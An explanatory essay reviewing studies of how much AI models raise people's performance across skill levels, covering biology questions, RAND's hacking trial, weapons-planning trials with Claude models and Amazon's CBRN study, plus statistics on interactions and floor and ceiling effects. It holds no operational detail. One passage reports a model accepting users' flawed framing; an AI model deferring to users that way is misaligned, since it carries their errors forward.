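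Checking is only useful to someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and these novices often couldn't. When those with AI said they were 100 per cent confident, they were right about 45 per cent of the time. For the internet group, the figure was about 35 per cent.

AI access also raised the share of responses in which people corrected a major error, by an estimated 37 percentage points (interval 6 to 67). The researchers suspect that these corrections account for more of the gain than the models' explanations do. Participants, however, most often named explanations of concepts as the most useful help, and only 12 per cent named error detection. All of this comes from comparing people who chose to behave differently, so it doesn't establish that a given novice would improve by checking less or correcting more.

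Good users must do more than copy, however. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) discusses work by Riedl and Weidmann, who estimated people's ability to solve problems alone separately from their ability to solve them with AI. They found that these abilities were statistically distinct. People also improved on questions the AI couldn't solve alone, and those who gained most on these questions tended to gain most on the ones it could solve. This fits Anand's finding that prior knowledge didn't predict who learned best with a language model.

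### The same pattern in other fields

Studies of medical advice have found a gap similar to the one in biology. The best-known general evidence is older than most research on chatbots. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores, so that experiments with different tasks can be compared on one scale.

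People with AI beat people without it by an effect size of 0.64, which is medium to large, but they fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. The combination beat humans alone by 0.46 when humans were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. A person made the final decision in nearly all of these systems. The researchers explain the difference by saying that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine.

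Chatbots can explain themselves and answer questions, but so far they haven't done better than that earlier AI, most of which was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. People with AI beat people without it by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's own score, so the rest couldn't show whether a user made the model worse. The exact figures call for some caution because AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The agreement with the older, hand-built analysis is reassuring.

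Results varied widely between experiments. Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, and crowdworkers (people paid to do small jobs online) gained less from AI than other participants did. Both findings are correlations across studies that differed in many other ways. Even so, the second suggests that studies that recruit crowdworkers because they are cheap may underestimate uplift for other people.

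Some of the shortfall may come from how researchers set up these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to learn, for example from feedback on whether their answers were right. Studies with that feedback showed somewhat better results, though the evidence is tentative.

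### What the model's own score can tell an evaluator

Users can score lower with a model than the model scores alone. This is an argument for treating uplift as relational, since nobody could have worked out the novices' scores from the models' scores. It also gives the fixed-ceiling view some of its best support. If a novice could match the model by copying its answers, the novice's shortfall is a bad habit, and bad habits are a poor safeguard. Scale Labs concluded that a model's capability doesn't determine risk by itself. A defender of the fixed-ceiling view could accept that and still argue that safety planning should use the model's own score.

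The score of a "model alone" depends partly on the competence of whoever wrote the questions and on how the test was run. Benchmark writers have already decided which details matter, and they often supply the possible answers too. A novice with their own goal has to do that work before prompting the model. In *ChatBench*, the accuracy of a model that had to reply with a single letter differed from its users' accuracy by 21 points on average. The difference fell to 10 points when the model could answer freely. Hong and colleagues likewise suspect that benchmarks may exaggerate how useful a model is to untrained novices, and that their own trial may have underestimated what more proficient novices could do.

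One remedy is to train the participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests in chemistry and biology, reports that people with experience of uplift studies said participants often use AI less than expected, though some had also seen participants use it too much. When the aim is to find the most a model could contribute, most of those consulted wanted participants who had been trained or already knew such tools. The measured score is then closer to what a practised user would get, but less informative about an ordinary user.

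People using a model can also score higher than the model does alone. One set of experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used the same interface and pool of participants for different tasks. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone scored 55 per cent on the reviews and 81 per cent on the birds, and with the AI they scored 69 and 90. The AI gave more uplift on the reviews, 14 points against 9, even though people would have done better on that task to leave the decision to the AI. An evaluator who published only the uplift would miss this, and one who published only the AI's score would report the same result for both tasks.

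## A hacking trial that compared skill levels

The biology studies gave AI only to novices, so they couldn't show whether more skilled people gain more from it or less. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial that compared people at two levels of technical skill as they tried to break into practice computer systems. RAND ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. AI seemed to help novices more, but the trial was too small to be conclusive.

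### Two tiers and three attack chains

The trial had 157 participants. Half could use AI, and half were in control groups without it. RAND sorted them into novices and "technical participants", which was a broad label. A follow-up report, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), describes the technical participants as fairly technically advanced and mentions that some had a background in cybersecurity. The trial studied attackers below the level of expert hackers, so it compares people at the bottom of the skill range with people somewhere in the middle.

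The tasks were three attack chains, each a complete break-in divided into a series of questions. The tasks covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Participants had up to eight hours and used the models as chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant, and Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence that novices gain more as limited. The results apply only to people using 2025 chatbots,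 since Sperisen and colleagues found that a 2026 AI agent could solve each of the challenges in under an hour with little guidance.

The speed figures need extra caution because they leave out everyone who failed. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, but the people who finish may still differ. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, they were probably slow, and their times would make AI look less useful than it was to novices who would have finished without it.

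### Help with getting started

Novices gained the most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step.

When a task has several steps, raising the chance of passing an early step adds fewer percentage points to the chance of finishing. In an invented example, a novice has a 30 per cent chance of passing the first of three steps and a 50 per cent chance of passing each of the others. The chance of finishing is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent. If AI raises the first chance to 60 per cent and changes nothing else, the chance of finishing becomes 15 per cent. Both chances have doubled, but the chance of passing the first step has risen by 30 percentage points and the chance of finishing by only 7.5. If one later step is almost impossible,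 the gain in completions will be too small for any ordinary trial to detect.

The same arithmetic supports Aguirre and colleagues' advice to focus measurement on bottlenecks. AI can at most double the success rate of a step that people already pass half the time, but it could increase the rate twentyfold for a step they pass 5 per cent of the time. Completions of the whole chain would then rise by the same factor.

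Few novices got far, so the trial had little chance of detecting an effect of AI on the later questions. This may also explain the pattern. The trial is better evidence that AI helped people start than that it was useless afterwards.

### Refusals as a cost in persistence

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40 per cent of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that refusals made participants less efficient.

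For these users, a refusal was more an extra effort than a complete block, and how much it deters people depends on how much effort they are willing to make. If one person has a 90 per cent chance of trying again after each refusal and another has a 50 per cent chance, then after three refusals the first has a 73 per cent chance of still trying and the second only about 13 per cent. Three refusals would therefore stop most people like the second but only about a quarter of people like the first, even if both had the same technical skill.

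Skill could also matter when a model refuses to help with a step, because a technical participant may be able to do it by hand, while a novice may only be able to ask again. It is also hard to say how real attackers would compare with the participants, who had limited time but didn't have to worry about the police.

The trial therefore measured uplift after refusals had reduced it, unlike Active Site's laboratory trial, where the models ran without safety classifiers. AI may also make people more persistent. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for attackers who keep going longer because they have AI.

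### How many people a comparison needs

A trial large enough to show that AI helps people on average is usually too small to show that it helps one group more than another. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). An interaction here is the difference between AI's effects on two groups, such as the 13 points between 18 and 5.

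Suppose a trial has *N* people, split equally between two skill levels, with half of each level getting AI. To estimate the average effect, researchers subtract the control group's average from the AI group's, and each of those averages comes from *N*/2 people. To estimate the difference between the skill levels, they need four averages, each from only *N*/4 people. If σ is the typical spread of individual results, the standard errors (the typical size of the errors due to chance) are

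average effect: 2σ/√*N*

difference between the groups' effects: 4σ/√*N*.

So the second estimate is twice as noisy. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, which means that detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times the sample. If the difference is half as large as the average effect, it takes sixteen times the sample. Gelman's examples all have an average effect of 20:

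| Effect in one group | Effect in the other | Difference | Sample needed, compared with detecting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | the same |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 4 times |
| 15 | 25 | 10 | 16 times |

The figure of 16 depends on an assumption about how much people vary, which one reader of Gelman's explanation called contentious. Gelman treats it as a default for cases where an effect is fairly stable. It would be wrong for a model that gave real help to technical users and none to novices, because an ordinary trial could detect a difference that large. The differences that would matter most to a regulator may therefore be the easiest to find, if researchers recruit enough of both groups. If one group is only a tenth of the sample, the trial needs almost three times as many people as it would with equal groups.

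The same arithmetic gives the 10 per cent chance in the *Principles and Guidelines* example if the sample has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the average effect and the difference is half as large as that effect. Trials that do detect such a difference will exaggerate it more than threefold on average, because only unusually large estimates reach significance.

Gelman's formulas give a rough idea of what the RAND trial could detect. Suppose the two tiers were equal in size, all 157 people attempted the easiest chain, and between a fifth and a half completed it. The 95 per cent interval around the 13-point difference would then extend at least 25 points in each direction, so novices might really have gained 35 points more than technical participants, or 10 points less. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points would need about 1,200 to 1,900 people.

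Even a precise estimate wouldn't show that skill caused the difference, because RAND could randomly assign AI access but not technical skill. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, distinguishes asking how one treatment's effect varies between existing groups from asking what two treatments do together. RAND's comparison is of the first kind. Technical participants may also have been more used to chatbots, or more confident, so a novice who took a programming course wouldn't necessarily end up gaining 5 points instead of 18. Whether skill caused the difference matters a great deal for predicting what will happen as novices learn, but not for identifying which existing groups gain most.

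### Who gains more depends on the scale

Suppose AI raises novices' chance of success from 1 to 4 per cent and experts' from 40 to 60 per cent. Experts gain more percentage points (20 against 3), but novices' chance of success quadruples while experts' rises by only half.

*Issues With Interactions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) gives an example with simulated data on a mentoring programme meant to stop employees from quitting. Mentoring cut the share who quit from 4.5 to 1.1 per cent among remote workers and from 46 to 32.1 per cent among on-site workers. The reduction in percentage points was four times as large for on-site workers, but the proportional reduction was larger for remote workers, at 76 per cent against 30 per cent. Rohrer and Arslan think the decision being made should determine which scale to use. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible during the period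 studied should mentor the on-site staff.

Percentage points are also the right scale for counting extra attacks, provided the size of each group is taken into account. If 100,000 novices and 1,000 experts each made one attempt, the gains in the first example would produce 3,000 extra successes by novices and 200 by experts. If the groups were the same size, experts would account for most of the increase. Ratios are more useful for predicting how quickly incidents caused by one group will grow from their present level.

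Some difference between groups is almost guaranteed. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if a treatment and a characteristic both affect an outcome, the treatment's effect must vary with that characteristic when measured in points, in ratios or in both. Suppose AI adds 10 percentage points to everyone's chance of success. Someone who started at 10 per cent has doubled their chances, while someone who started at 50 per cent has raised theirs by only a fifth. So if skill affects success without AI, and AI also affects success, uplift must vary with skill on at least one of these scales. The claim that the size of uplift varies with skill is therefore close to a mathematical truth, and it is much less informative than it sounds unless it comes with a scale and an amount.

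In the RAND trial, novices had the larger gain in points. If they also started from a lower completion rate, as one would expect, their gain was also larger as a ratio.

### Floors and ceilings

AI can't change much when a task is so hard that almost everyone fails or so easy that almost everyone succeeds. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, explain this with a medical treatment. Some patients will live with or without it, some will die with or without it, and the treatment can save only the rest. If 65 per cent of the patients in a trial can be saved this way, the treatment raises survival by 65 percentage points. A trial with sicker or healthier patients would find a smaller effect from the same treatment.

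On RAND's harder chains, nearly everyone was going to fail with or without AI. On the easiest chain, nearly all the technical participants may have been able to finish without it. If 95 per cent of them could, AI could have raised their success rate by at most 5 percentage points.

Floors and ceilings can even reverse the apparent pattern. Suppose AI triples everyone's odds of success, whatever their skill. With invented starting points, the results would be:

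| | Novice | Skilled person |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 50% → 75% (+25 points) | 95% → 98% (+3 points) |
| Hard task | 1% → 3% (+2 points) | 40% → 67% (+27 points) |

Measuring the same boost, a researcher who used only the easy task would report that AI helps less skilled people more, while one who used only the hard task would report the opposite. RAND's result of 18 points against 5 looks like the first row. The trial had no chain of medium difficulty, on which technical participants had room to improve but weren't almost certain to fail, so it may have missed the level of difficulty at which they gain most.

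When strong users already solve most tasks, speed can show gains from AI that solve rates miss. In November 2025 the training company Hack The Box ran a contest in which 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams without AI attempted 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high across all teams but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5 per cent. The best team without AI solved all 36 challenges, so the top AI teams had little room to achieve a higher solve rate. Their speed advantage, however, was 4.1 times, compared with 1.4 times across all teams. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, adds that weaker teams with AI were 12.5 per cent slower than comparable teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

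So whether AI helped weaker or stronger teams more depends on whether we measure solve rates or speed. The contest is much weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Teams weren't assigned AI at random, and Hack The Box sells the kind of training that its report recommends. The company also sorted teams by their rank in the contest itself, which doesn't measure how skilled they were beforehand because a team could have ranked high by using AI well.

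### Skill levelling

Aguirre and colleagues suggest that novices' larger gains may be an example of skill levelling, the pattern in which AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones. The best-known evidence comes from office work, and *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main studies. Noy and Zhang (2023) tested ChatGPT with 444 college-educated professionals. It saved them time and improved the quality of their work by about 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out scores are), and the weaker performers gained more. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. On average, the agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30 to 34 per cent, while the most experienced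 barely changed.

Cruces and colleagues point out that people in the same job tend to be similar because employers selected them. They therefore recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina whose education varied widely, and had them analyse a business problem and answer an email from a boss. Half could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With AI, both groups improved and the gap fell to 0.139, about a quarter of its size without AI. Scores in the AI group were still well spread out, so a ceiling on scores doesn't explain the smaller gap.

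In this trial, the less educated group gained about 0.41 standard deviations more from AI than the other group. By Gelman's formula, a trial as small as RAND's, which had 157 participants, would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference that large.

The chat records suggest why the gap closed. People who relied heavily on the assistant did well even when they put in little time and effort. If everyone hands in roughly what the model wrote, their scores will converge regardless of what they know. The more educated participants stayed slightly ahead partly because they wrote more detailed prompts and organised the work better. Some of the levelling disappeared when everyone answered follow-up questions without AI. The less educated people who had used it earlier did slightly better than those who hadn't, but they scored 0.2 standard deviations below the more educated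 AI users.

### Where AI widens the gap

A field experiment with small businesses in Kenya found the opposite of levelling. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave some entrepreneurs an assistant built on GPT-4, a model from 2023. According to Columbia Business School, the 640 participants ran businesses such as farms, restaurants and internet cafés. The researchers detected no average effect on revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15 per cent better.

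Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose to follow different parts of it. A safety evaluator who read only the conversations could not have distinguished the people AI helped from the people it harmed.

The Argentine participants had to produce a good email, which a model can write, while the Kenyan entrepreneurs had to pick good advice and act on it in a particular business, where results took time to appear. That difference in tasks probably explains more of the difference in results than the countries or the models do. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found a similar divide across experiments on complex work, with ambiguity mattering more than complexity. Gains were most consistent on structured tasks. On tasks that were ambiguous or called for judgement, the gap between strong and weak performers sometimes persisted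 or grew.

Skill at drawing out and checking a model's answers can widen a gap, as can experience in a field. In Anand's self-study experiment, the people who were worst at this gained little or did worse. Findings on who gains more also differ within the same kind of work. In three experiments with 4,867 software developers, reviewed by Cruces and colleagues, Cui and colleagues found that a coding assistant helped the less experienced more. But Daniotti and colleagues (2026), using data on more than 160,000 developers, found that the gains went mainly to experienced ones.

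Hacking has features of both kinds of task. The first steps of an attack chain are often standard, and people find out quickly whether an attempt has worked, so we would expect AI to help novices there. Later steps may require choosing between several plausible leads, which is closer to the Kenyan entrepreneurs' problem. This difference could explain RAND's finding that novices gained most at the start, but a floor effect on the later questions could explain it equally well.

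AI can narrow the gap between skill levels in a one-day trial but have a different effect over several years. CyLab Academy (2026) examined its student hacking competitions from 2021 to 2026 and found that newcomers were arriving better prepared than any earlier group in the data. But since AI tools became common, returning students have improved at nearly half the earlier pace, even after accounting for how long each student had used the platform. AI may be giving beginners a faster start while leaving them to learn less. Alternatively, AI may now do so much of the work behind newcomers' scores that those scores have less room to rise when they return.

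## Weapons-planning trials with students, novices and experts

RAND's hacking trial left out expert hackers, but weapons-planning trials have included more skilled participants, including people with doctorates and a few specialists in defence against biological and chemical weapons. Participants usually work either with a model or with the internet alone. They write an attack plan or a laboratory protocol, which specialists grade but nobody carries out. The organisers recruited very different people, sometimes under the same label, so a result from one trial may tell us little about the users in another.

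### Two trials from 2024

In 2024 RAND reported on a trial in which 15 teams planned biological attacks. It had randomly assigned the teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The plans made with a model were not significantly more workable than the others (P = 0.64), according to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is out of date. The trial also showed little about how uplift differs between kinds of user. RAND used several types of team, but each team produced one joint plan, so the comparison rested on only 15 results.

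OpenAI's trial of the same year, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, reported results separately for 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some training. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by an average of 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

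These results are weak evidence that experts gain more than students, because the difference between the groups was even less certain than the gains themselves. If the experts' gain of 0.88 had only just reached the usual standard for significance, which is about twice the standard error, its standard error would be about 0.45. If the students' scores varied as much as the experts', the standard error of the difference between the two gains would be √2 × 0.45, or about 0.63, which is as large as the difference itself. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in three.

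The trial also used two versions of the model. Gupta and colleagues list them as GPT-4 and a research variant, which had weaker safeguards. If the experts had the research variant and the students had GPT-4, the experts' larger gain could be due entirely to fewer refusals. The groups would then have differed in both user and model, and the trial could not show which difference mattered.

### PhD scientists and Claude

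Anthropic's 2024 trial of Claude 3, with 30 experts, also found no significant uplift. In 2025, Anthropic reported that participants with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The 2025 groups had eight to ten people, according to Gupta and colleagues, so these results are weak evidence for ranking the two models, even for one kind of user.

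Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a trial with biologists who had PhD-level training but no expertise in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that scientists had already published. The graders checked each protocol for 18 possible mistakes, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Six people had only the internet, and the others used versions of the models without safeguards against harmful requests:

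| | People or runs | Days to finish | Average fatal mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone, as an agent | 5 | – | 4.0 |

People using Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group. But nobody wrote a complete one, and the best still contained two fatal mistakes. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat an average below 1.8 fatal mistakes per protocol as notable.

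Users of Opus 4.5 made fewer fatal mistakes than users of its successor, Opus 4.6. But the Opus 4.5 users had an extra day over which to spread their 16 hours, and Anthropic warns that differences in trial conditions may explain some of the results. The extra day might have reversed the order of the two models. Chance might also have done so, since each group had only ten people.

The last row is more surprising. Working alone, the model made about as few fatal mistakes as the biologists who used it, and each of its five protocols scored at least as well as the median biologist's. Novices answering biology questions had also failed to improve on the model alone, which their lack of expertise could explain, but these biologists had doctorates. Five runs are too few to show that the biologists added nothing, but their training plainly didn't give them a large advantage over the model alone.

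Specialists seemed to do better. More than a dozen experts, including virologists and biosecurity researchers, worked with Mythos Preview on plans for a catastrophic attack, and most produced a plan they thought had only narrow gaps. Ten PhD-level biologists attempted a similar exercise, and outside graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to work. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies abilities people already have. That may be right, but the specialists, unlike the biologists, judged their own plans, and neither exercise is reported with a control group.

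Several of the specialists also said the model was most useful on topics the user knew least about. One of them cautioned that people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field, so a model may seem most helpful where its user is least able to judge it. This caution applies to much of the evidence on uplift.

### Generalists and specialists with the same model

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a chemistry trial in which seven PhD chemists used the model and three used only the internet. Anthropic calls them non-experts, presumably because they didn't specialise in weapons. Active Site and the Amazon study described below would both have excluded all ten as far too experienced. The chemists with the model did better than those without it, but the control group of three was too small to show by how much. Anthropic also observed that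 the model gave more help to users who had more scientific expertise and put more effort into elicitation.

Another exercise in the same card seemed to show the reverse. Six PhD-level biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three specialised in plant disease and three did not. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge, and considered it the strongest piece of evidence that the model might substitute for a world-leading specialist.

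If generalists and specialists were equally good at the task, generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five. The result is therefore consistent with the model having made them equal, but with only six teams it is also consistent with a modest advantage for either side. Every team had the model, so the exercise didn't measure how far apart generalists and specialists would have been without it. Instead of a control group, the exercise relied on the graders' estimate that the work would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days.

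When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, for a system card published in September, the two specialist teams did slightly better than the three generalist teams. The graders couldn't reliably tell which submissions came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. But the specialists noticed a conflict between resistance genes that the model hadn't mentioned. Anthropic also found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while other users carried them forward. The model tended to accept the user's framing, so it gave worse answers when questions were poorly posed.

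The three chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 disagreed about how much it had helped them. On a scale from 0 to 4, two rated its uplift 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. The third gave it 0, meaning it provided nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

The newest results come from two exercises with Mythos 5.2 in November, each with 16 participants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main findings from the model's system card. Thirteen participants in one exercise and 14 in the other thought they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team of specialists. The participants' opinions are weak evidence, since they saw only how they did with the model. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed Anthropic's higher danger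 threshold, but he wants the company to say what result would have led it to conclude otherwise. He doubts that this method would give warning of a sudden jump in capability.

An ordinary customer would also get less help than these participants did. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The difference in uplift between a member of the public and an approved biologist therefore depends partly on which version each is allowed to use.

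### Students with a floor and a ceiling

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon, working with outside weapons experts, published a much larger study of 527 participants, all with limited training. Participants in the biology group, for instance, had to have completed at least one college-level course in a subject like microbiology or genetics, but could not have finished a degree in the field. The nuclear group had a maximum level of training but no minimum, because ordinary coursework teaches little that would help with smuggling nuclear material.

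Gupta and colleagues excluded complete novices because they thought novices couldn't turn instructions into action. That is plausible, but it assumes something about who gains from AI that an uplift study could have tested. They excluded experts for two reasons. The first was that safety frameworks are mostly meant to assess whether a model newly enables people who couldn't otherwise pose a threat, which is a fair reason if that is the question being studied. The second was that experts' existing ability would inflate the measured effect. That doesn't follow when the control group also contains experts, because their ability raises both groups' averages. If experts already scored near the top of the scale, including them would more likely shrink the measured effect.

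The study measured the model's effect on writing a plan separately from its effect on improving one. One group planned for a day with the model, another planned for a day with a search engine, and a third started with a search engine and came back for a second day to revise their plans with the model. Generative uplift, as Gupta and colleagues call it, is the difference between the first plans of people who started with the model and those of people who started without it. Revisionist uplift is the difference between the third group's first drafts and their revised plans. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the revisionist uplift could come from the four extra hours of work.

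In at least one of the four fields, the model either significantly improved plans or significantly worsened them, depending on whether people started with a blank page or their own draft. The participants came from the same pool and had the same model.

The graders didn't know which plans had involved AI. For "material" uplift, Gupta and colleagues required a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scale, both in writing and in revising. The graders also judged how often the model's instruction reached the level of an experienced teacher with a PhD:

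| Field | Instruction at expert level or above | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological rows of the table are good evidence that uplift depends on more than the quality of the model's answers. The model taught at an expert level about equally often in both fields, but only the radiological plans met the test for material uplift. Perhaps the search engine was already a better source for chemistry, or perhaps the chemistry students needed less teaching. The study can't separate these explanations because each of the four fields had a different group of students, chosen for their coursework in that field.

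The study tested the model before its release. Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at the weaknesses the study had found and updated its content filters. In a second round of tests, the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds.

### Whose uplift matters?

People who study these risks disagree about whether to worry more about novices or experts. On one view, experts will get dangerous help from a model first because they ask better questions, catch more mistakes and start closer to success. Tests on novices would then reveal the danger too late. Two past attacks give this view some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and the anthrax letters of 2001 probably came from a senior American biodefence researcher.

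On the other view, novices matter more because there are so many of them, and lack of knowledge used to hold them back. Even a tiny gain can add many attacks in a large enough group. The United States has very roughly 1,500 people without a biology doctorate for each person with one. If both groups were equally likely to attempt an attack, a gain of 30 percentage points for the experts would add about as many attacks as a gain of 0.02 points for everyone else.

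No trial could detect a gain of 0.02 points. Active Site's trial of 153 novices had an uncertainty of several points in each direction, so a finding of "no significant uplift" for novices doesn't refute the argument from numbers. But the argument is weaker than it looks. One fatal mistake is enough to make a plan fail, so a model can improve almost every novice's plan without adding a single success. Experts may also be able to do more damage per attempt, and they are more likely to have access to a laboratory.

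Whether experts succeed before novices depends on how the model helps. Suppose a novice's plan has twelve fatal mistakes and an expert's has three. If a model removes three mistakes from anyone's plan, the expert succeeds and the novice still has nine. Tests with experts would then give early warning about novices. But suppose people mostly copy the model, and its plans have four fatal mistakes. The novice goes from twelve to four, the expert gains nothing, and both fail. When a later model makes no fatal mistakes, both succeed at the same time. Tests with experts would have given no warning, so evaluators would do better to test the model alone.

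The virology trial looks more like copying, since PhD biologists with Mythos Preview did about as well as the model by itself. The crop-disease exercises do too, since generalists came close to specialists or passed them. The weapons specialists' plans are evidence against copying, as is Anthropic's observation that users with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5. It may well be that ordinary scientific training no longer adds much to a written plan, while deep knowledge of the exact problem still does. This is partly a guess, because none of these trials gave the same model and the same weapons task to complete novices and to specialists, with a control group for each.

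The Amazon study counts against a simple version of the novice argument. If missing knowledge were the only thing holding students back, a model that usually gave expert-level chemistry instruction should have improved their chemical plans more than a search engine did. Any extra improvement was too small to count as material. These students had taken at least one relevant course, however, and the study provides no evidence about people who hadn't.

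There is even less laboratory evidence. Gupta and colleagues list three earlier laboratory trials: Active Site's, the Los Alamos pilot, and an Anthropic trial with eight participants that found no evidence of uplift. No published laboratory trial seems to have compared experienced biologists with and without AI. This matters because planning is the part of the work a user can most easily copy. At the bench, an expert can see that something has gone wrong and adjust, so experts may keep more of their advantage there, or gain more from a model's advice.

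Experts differ so much from one another that randomly assigning a small number of them can easily produce lopsided groups. One might be a postdoctoral researcher with three years of cell culture experience, and another a professor with twenty years in virology. A crossover trial would reduce this problem by comparing each expert with themselves. Each would do one task with a model and a similar task without it, and half would start with the model.

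### Law-abiding stand-ins

As far as the organisers knew, none of the participants in these trials wanted to hurt anyone. For the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, largely through professors, university mailing lists and social media. Participants received a page describing a fictional attacker's life, motives and path to extremism, along with a target and a budget, and wrote their plans in that person's voice.

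Random assignment makes the groups in a trial comparable with each other, but the participants probably still differ from real attackers in ways that change how much AI helps. These participants had a day or two, while an attacker might work for months. The extra time would give a model more chances to help, but it would also give someone without a model more time to search. Amazon's participants had facilitators who checked on them and sorted out technical problems, while a lone attacker would have nobody to ask and might value a model's company and advice more. Real attackers would also have to get past the safeguards, which Anthropic had removed for its trials.

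Persistence could matter as much as knowledge. A paid volunteer who finds a task tedious has little reason to keep asking for better answers, whereas an attacker may care intensely about the result. But an attacker with an extreme ideology may be worse than a bored student at noticing when a model's answer supports a bad idea. It isn't clear which way using volunteers in place of attackers biases the estimates, and the direction may vary between attackers.

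The success rates in these studies are specialists' guesses, which vary with the specialist's field. For the biological plans written with Amazon's model, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6 per cent, while experts on terrorism and security put it at 19.6 per cent. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure. They also looked at a database of real plots, which included 89 biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent. Of these, 23 used one, and none of the 89 caused a hundred or more casualties.

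## Medical advice from chatbots and the skill of asking

By 2024, about one in six American adults asked a chatbot about their health at least once a month. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much ordinary people gain from this. In their Oxford-led trial, people with a chatbot were worse than people without one at naming what might be wrong with a patient, even though the chatbots alone almost always named a relevant condition.

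### A trial with the general public

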